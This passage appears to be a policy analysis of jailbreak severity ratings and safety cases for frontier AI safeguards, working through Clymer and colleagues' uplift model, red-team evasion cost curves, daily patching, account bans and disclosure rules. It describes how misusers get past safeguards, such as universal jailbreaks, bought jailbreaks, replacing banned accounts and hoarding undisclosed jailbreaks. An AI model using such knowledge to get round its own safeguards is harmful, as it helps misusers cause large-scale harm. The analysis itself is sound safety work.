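He also cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt. If the proof holds, a rule that treats any jailbreak as grounds for withdrawal would eventually remove every model. But the proof doesn't show how long people would need to find a gap or how much they would gain from it, and a severity score has to account for that gain.

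OpenAI was missing from Anthropic's first list of partners, and Techzine doubted that OpenAI would accept a rival's scheme. In November 2026, five months after the withdrawal, Tom's Hardware reported that the Frontier Model Forum, which includes both companies, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system as a common standard. The system, which had not yet been adopted, would grade a jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and how easy it is to deploy.

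## Can a safety case rely on fast fixes when misusers adapt?

A severity scale helps a developer decide how to respond to one jailbreak. To justify keeping a dangerous model in service, the developer also has to show that the harm from all jailbreaks, including undiscovered ones, will stay acceptable. According to Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, AI companies argued until about May 2025 that their models lacked dangerous abilities. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were saying that their strongest models might have such abilities in biology, so the argument for release came to depend on safeguards.

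In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues worked through an example of such an argument for a hypothetical developer. The argument relies on the developer patching known jailbreaks every day and correcting the whole deployment within a month if the risk approaches an agreed limit. It is fairly convincing when the misuser is a lone novice whose project takes months, but much less so for quick harms or well-organised misusers.

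### What the developer has to show

The top claim is that the AI assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the expected amount of large-scale harm above a threshold *T*. *T* is a number, such as deaths or financial losses per year, so a developer whose policy describes risk levels in words must first convert them to numbers. The developer in the example accepts that its model would be dangerous without safeguards, and aims to reduce the risk to that of a less capable model without safeguards.

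Three further claims support the top one:

- The assistant can push risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
- That route stays below the threshold as long as the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its procedures.
- The safeguards will stay in place, and keep working, for as long as the service runs.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. Much of the evidence for the claims is expert judgement, for example about which routes to harm exist and which requests a novice would make when following them.

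### Measuring the effort to get past the safeguards

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the project, and red team members try to get the model to answer them. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). For each tester, this produces a safeguard evasion cost curve, which relates the time spent getting past the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. The developer then combines the curves and extends them to larger numbers of requests.

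Clymer and colleagues make the test easier than real misuse. Testers may start with the easiest requests, while a novice would need answers in the order the project requires. Testers can also use other AI models and buy jailbreaks on black markets. Contractors earn a bonus for getting past the safeguards and own no shares in the company, and the developer drops those who do much worse than others. Members of the public can also take part through a bounty programme that pays only for success.

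Bans would disrupt the test, because testers would spend much of their time opening accounts. Instead, the developer leaves the accounts open, tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds the time they would have needed to open a new account. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team cannot use. If a tester needs 40 hours to get an answer and would have lost five accounts that each take ten hours to replace, the developer records 90 hours on the curve.

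Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer needs to measure the cost of bans only once for a given set of identity checks. That seems optimistic, since resellers and thieves keep finding new ways to supply accounts.

Patching is harder to test. In the example service, the developer retrains the model and its classifiers every 24 hours on jailbreaks that the classifiers caught, people reported, or the developer bought. A tester with a universal jailbreak could finish all the requests in an afternoon, before the next patch. Clymer and colleagues assume that a real novice would benefit from at most three answers a day, because acting on them takes the rest of his time. So in the test, the developer patches after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

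This makes patching more frequent in the test than in the real service, so the measured effort is realistic only if the three-a-day assumption holds. Someone who needs instructions could ask for a month's worth on the first day and follow them later, but someone who needs help with problems as they arise can't, because he doesn't yet know what to ask. The developer could check how much the assumption matters by running part of the test without the three-answer limit.

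If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the test contains too few patches to measure their effect. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer then edit each jailbreak into several versions and give them to different testers. This gives a more reliable measure of how long an advantage lasts once patching begins. But the developer writes these versions, so they may not resemble those a misuser would develop after an old jailbreak fails.

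### From hours of effort to expected harm

A developer who learns that each answer costs a novice 20 hours still doesn't know how much harm the service will do. Clymer and colleagues calculate this with an uplift model, which compares expected harm with and without the assistant. It uses these quantities:

- *a* is the number of attempts per year, and *D* is the expected damage from each success.
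- *f*(*t*) describes how much time novices are willing to spend on an attempt.
- *p*₀(*t*), *p*₁(*t*) and *p*₂(*t*) are the chances that an attempt of length *t* succeeds with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant, and with a protected one.
- *Q* is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time when nothing blocks him.
- *E*(*r*) is the total time needed to get past the safeguards for *r* requests, which comes from the red team's curves.

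The expected harm per year with no assistant is *R*₀, and with the protected assistant it is *R*₂:

*R*₀ = *aD* ∫ *p*₀(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*R*₂ = *aD* ∫ *p*₂(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The uplift is *U* = *R*₂ − *R*₀. The printed formula for *R*₀ uses *p*₁, the curve for the unprotected assistant. This is apparently a misprint, since Clymer and colleagues define a separate curve for the case without an assistant.

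The remaining formula connects the red team's results to the chance of success:

*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

Without safeguards, a novice takes time *r*/*Q* to make *r* requests. With safeguards, the novice also spends time *E*(*r*) getting past them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten novices a year make an attempt, each willing to spend ten weeks on it, and that a success causes 1,000 units of harm. Each week of work raises the chance of success by 0.02 percentage points without the assistant and by 0.1 points with an unprotected assistant. If safeguards make a week's worth of help take four weeks to get, each week raises the chance by 0.025 points.

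| Situation | Chance of success after 10 weeks | Expected harm per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.2% | 20 | none |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 100 | 80 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.25% | 25 | 5 |

With the formula as printed, *R*₀ would be 100, and the protected assistant's existence would seem to prevent 75 units of harm a year.

Even the corrected formula can give a negative uplift, because the model assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order however long the answers take. If the safeguards made each week's worth of help take ten weeks, the chance of success would be only 0.1%, which is lower than with no assistant. A sensible novice would continue without the assistant, so the developer should treat the uplift as zero. A novice might also use his jailbreaks only for the questions he can't answer elsewhere, and the model would then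 underestimate the uplift.

### One month to respond

The last of Clymer and colleagues' three rules requires the developer to act before the estimated risk crosses the threshold. In the example, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. The month is a placeholder for a developer's own cautious estimate of the time it needs.

To check whether a month is short enough, the researchers simulate a sudden collapse of the safeguards. Novices begin their attempts at random times. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak becomes available. Each novice keeps the progress he has already made and from then on advances as quickly as he would with an unprotected assistant. Averaged over many runs, the risk starts to rise after the collapse, passes the threshold about three months later, and then levels off. A developer that restricted access within a month would therefore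 act in time even if no repair worked.

The three-month figure comes from example settings, and Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The delay has a more general cause, which is that novices who finish soon after the collapse did most of their work while the safeguards still held.

In the ten-week example, the margin depends heavily on the threshold. A novice who finishes *w* weeks after the collapse has worked for *w* weeks without safeguards and 10 − *w* weeks with them. The uplift at that time is 5 + 7.5*w* units a year, up to a maximum of 80. The risk crosses a threshold of 50 units after six weeks, so a one-month limit is short enough, but it crosses a threshold of 30 after a little over three weeks, so a month is too long.

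Restoring the safeguards stops the uplift from rising but doesn't immediately reduce it, because novices in the middle of a project keep what they gained. If the developer restores the safeguards after four weeks, the uplift stays at 35 units for another six weeks before falling.

When the developer starts counting the month also matters. In the summary of the safety case, the month begins when the developer notices the risk rising towards the threshold. In the full version, it begins when the developer identifies risk above the threshold, which could permit weeks of excessive risk. The top claim needs the summary's stricter wording.

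Under either wording, the month begins only when the developer notices the problem. If the risk passes the threshold three months after the collapse and the response takes one month, the developer has at most two months to detect the problem. Anthropic needed about a month to distinguish complaints about its faulty Claude updates from ordinary complaints. If the security researcher who re-tested the Inception jailbreak is right, it still worked more than three months after he publicly described it, even though Anthropic believed it had fixed it.

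### What the assumptions leave out

The simulation contains one collapse, but an adaptive misuser who loses a jailbreak looks for another. In the ten-week example, if the safeguards are down for a share *s* of the time, novices work without them for that share of each project on average, and the long-run uplift is 5 + 75*s*. As before, *s* is *F*/(*F* + *S*), where *F* is the time to a fix and *S* the time until the next jailbreak. Suppose each repair takes 30 days and the next universal jailbreak appears ten days later. The safeguards are then down 75% of the time, and the uplift is about 61 units, above the threshold of 50, even though the developer meets its one-month limit every time.

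Clymer and colleagues' method can detect this, because the red team keeps working after release and the repeated jailbreaks would show up in its curves. The developer would then have to make repairs faster, make jailbreaks harder to find, or restrict access. To support the one-month limit, the developer would have to simulate a series of collapses, occurring as often as people actually find new jailbreaks, rather than a single collapse.

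The model also assumes a fixed number of independent attempts, spread evenly over the year, and the simulation assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't change this. But publicity would probably attract more people. If their projects take ten weeks, these newcomers do little to undermine the one-month limit, since the developer would act before they finished. Cooperation between misusers is a more serious problem, because if one novice succeeds and shares his method, later attempts start much closer to success, and the developer cannot take that knowledge back.

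Clymer and colleagues assume that the average red-teamer is more capable than the average novice misuser. That is plausible, but a novice can use a jailbreak that someone else found. Suppose 50 testers each spend 40 hours on the safeguards, while 10,000 members of the public each spend ten hours and are a tenth as productive. The testers put in 2,000 hours, and the public puts in the equivalent of 10,000 tester hours. Because many more people search after release, Clymer and colleagues let testers look for jailbreaks on the internet and buy them. This covers jailbreaks that people publish or sell, but not those they keep to themselves.

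The $30,000 limit excludes many of the misusers in the companies' threat reports, such as state-sponsored hackers and the operators of thousands of fraudulent accounts. For biological weapons, the limit fits what developers have said about their own models. According to Stein-Perlman's summary, they say the models could substantially help extremists but not states. For cyberattacks, a developer would need a separate argument about richer and more skilled groups.

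Cyberattacks can also cause harm in many ways, so it is hard to write a representative set of requests. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate work. If testers can't get help with those, misusers probably can't get help with harder ones.

A developer could try to cover all these doubts by choosing pessimistic values throughout, but Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and needlessly burdening companies. In the ten-week example, doubling the number of attempts, the damage and the weekly chance of success would multiply every estimate of harm by eight.

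### When access comes in pieces

Fast fixes should protect best against long projects because they keep interrupting the work. How much they protect depends on whether a misuser can carry progress from one short period of access to the next. If a project needs eight weeks of open access in total and each period counts in full, the calendar time is eight weeks divided by the share of time the system is open.

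| Situation, with a one-day fix | Share of time open | Calendar time to get 8 weeks of access |
|---|---|---|
| One person who needs 40 days to find each jailbreak | 2.4% | About 6 years |
| Ten such people who share what they find | 20% | 40 weeks |
| A hundred such people who share what they find | 71% | 11 weeks |
| One automated search that takes 7 hours | 77% | 10 weeks |

At 2.4%, few novices would persist. In the uplift model, a project adds almost nothing to the risk if it takes longer than novices are willing to spend on it. At 77%, the repairs delay the project by only about two weeks.

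Interruptions might delay a misuser more than the table suggests. If he wasted half of each one-day window working out where he had stopped, he would need twice as many windows, which would take about 12 years in the first case. Saving jailbreaks would make his access continuous, but he would still take about six years to find the 56 he needed.

He could finish much sooner if he needed answers more than time. At three answers a day, eight weeks of access provides 168 answers. If he could make good use of 30 answers from each one-day window, he would need only six windows and would finish in about eight months. The value of daily patching therefore depends heavily on the assumption that he uses three answers a day.

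Six years is also longer than any current model is likely to stay in service. Long before then, the misuser might switch to another company's model or one he has downloaded. A developer can reasonably claim that its own service won't give him eight weeks of help, but it can't reasonably claim that he won't get that help elsewhere.

### Harms that need weeks and harms that need minutes

Clymer and colleagues mostly consider harms that require help over days or weeks. They note that misusers might cause some harms much faster, and that a developer probably couldn't update its system in time. They leave this problem for future work. The next table covers the misuser who needs 40 days to find each jailbreak and shows how long he takes to get what he wants.

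| Time to fix | Harm that needs 8 weeks of access | Harm that needs 10 minutes of access |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | About 40 weeks | 40 days |
| 1 day | About 6 years | 40 days |
| 2.4 hours | About 61 years | 40 days |

Making repairs a hundred times faster turns a 40-week project into one that would outlast the misuser, but it doesn't delay the ten-minute harm, because he needs only one jailbreak and finishes before the developer can respond. To prevent such a harm, the developer has to make the first jailbreak harder to find, or block the answer even when a jailbreak succeeds.

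Peng and colleagues instead judge rapid response by how much harm each failure does. They expect it to work when failures are "relatively low-stakes", because the developer can repair the system before serious harm builds up. They consider it inadequate on its own when a single answer can directly cause substantial harm. For any threat, they think one of the main things to find out is how much a misuser must interact with the system.

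The two conditions often coincide, but not always:

| Misuse | Help needed | Harm from one success | What a fix within a day achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice's weapon project, as Anthropic describes it | Dozens of answers over weeks or months | Very large | Interrupts the project many times |
| Breaking into a network and copying a database, as in the espionage campaign Anthropic stopped in 2025 | About 3 to 10 hours | Large | Prevents later intrusions but often not the first |
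| Writing fraudulent emails | Minutes | Small for each email | Limits the number of victims |

Fraud is quick, but a fast repair still prevents much of the harm because the harm grows with the number of frauds. The network intrusion is the difficult case because it is both quick and serious. Weapon projects are slow enough to interrupt, but the developer must be confident that it will notice them, because a single success would be catastrophic.

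Peng and colleagues also consider whether people use a jailbreak for minor things before dangerous ones. If most people who find a jailbreak first use it to make the model swear, the developer gets an early warning. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's policy for severe risks, similarly argues that biological, chemical and cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes for a model that the developer can withdraw, because small-scale misuse will probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse happens.

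This expectation is reasonable for jailbreaks that circulate in public, but it fails when someone finds a jailbreak, tells nobody, and uses it first for what they most want. People planning something serious have the strongest reason to do this. A developer can test the expectation by checking the earliest uses of each jailbreak it finds. If dangerous requests often came first, the developer can't rely on an early warning.

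For quick harms, measures outside the AI system may do more than faster repairs. In the uplift model, such measures reduce *D*, the damage from a success, or the chance that an attempt succeeds. Clymer and colleagues give the example of using AI to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. If this halves the damage from each intrusion, it halves the expected harm from intrusions, including those that take only minutes and those by people the developer never detects.

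### What official guidance and company policies ask

Official guidance asks developers to plan for failing safeguards but leaves the speed of response mostly to them. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* lists five steps. Developers should state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The description should include "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other measures effective over time. The institute recommends reassessment because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were strong enough at release. The summary does not specify a number of days for repairs.

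The UK AI Security Institute later presented the work by Clymer and colleagues, some of whom were its own staff, as one way to connect such tests to decisions. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* recommends a continuous signal of risk after release, for example from a bounty programme, and a response "in a timely manner". The institute also expects some developers to need stricter thresholds or different threat models. Probably no single deadline suits every threat, since a month may be short for one kind of harm and far too long for another. But developers could still state a deadline for each threat and explain how they chose it.

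Anthropic has come closer to this than most, estimating that it would take one to ten days to adjust its classifiers against weapons of mass destruction. In the same report, Anthropic listed rapid response as a separate layer of protection and said it would keep checking whether the report's main points still held.

Company policies on severe risks focus on what must be in place before release. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy defined capability levels and the protections each required, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place before reaching the next level. A developer can keep such a commitment without promising how quickly it will repair a released model. Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes sections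 on published risk reports and their external review. These reports would be a natural place to publish repair times, which outside reviewers could check.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that the measures against misuse in the framework's second version point in sensible directions, but that it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. Without a stated level, a developer could call almost any repair time adequate. A safety case like Clymer and colleagues' would require the developer to state one, because the repair time has to fit inside the calculated delay before risk passes the threshold.

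New laws increasingly build these policies into reporting requirements, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. If a policy promises only a timely response, a regulator will struggle to show that the company broke its promise.

A developer could make the promises more precise by setting a repair deadline for each level of a severity scale, such as the draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5 returned. The deadlines should also reflect how quickly the harm can happen. If a critical jailbreak enables an intrusion within hours, the developer should block it or withdraw the model immediately, even if the proper repair takes weeks.

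Deadlines for fixing jailbreaks achieve little if reports arrive late. Barton-Cooper, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, writes that many companies offer no official way to report jailbreaks. Those that do almost always require researchers to sign confidentiality agreements that prevent them from telling governments or other developers, and each company grades severity by its own opaque rules. A researcher who can't find a reporting channel, or doesn't want to sign, may not report a jailbreak, and the developer's month to fix it doesn't start until someone does.

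The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have suggested good practice for programmes that reward or accept such reports, according to Professional Security. They started from how software companies handle reported security flaws. A developer that follows this advice should learn of some jailbreaks sooner, but only those that their finders choose to report.
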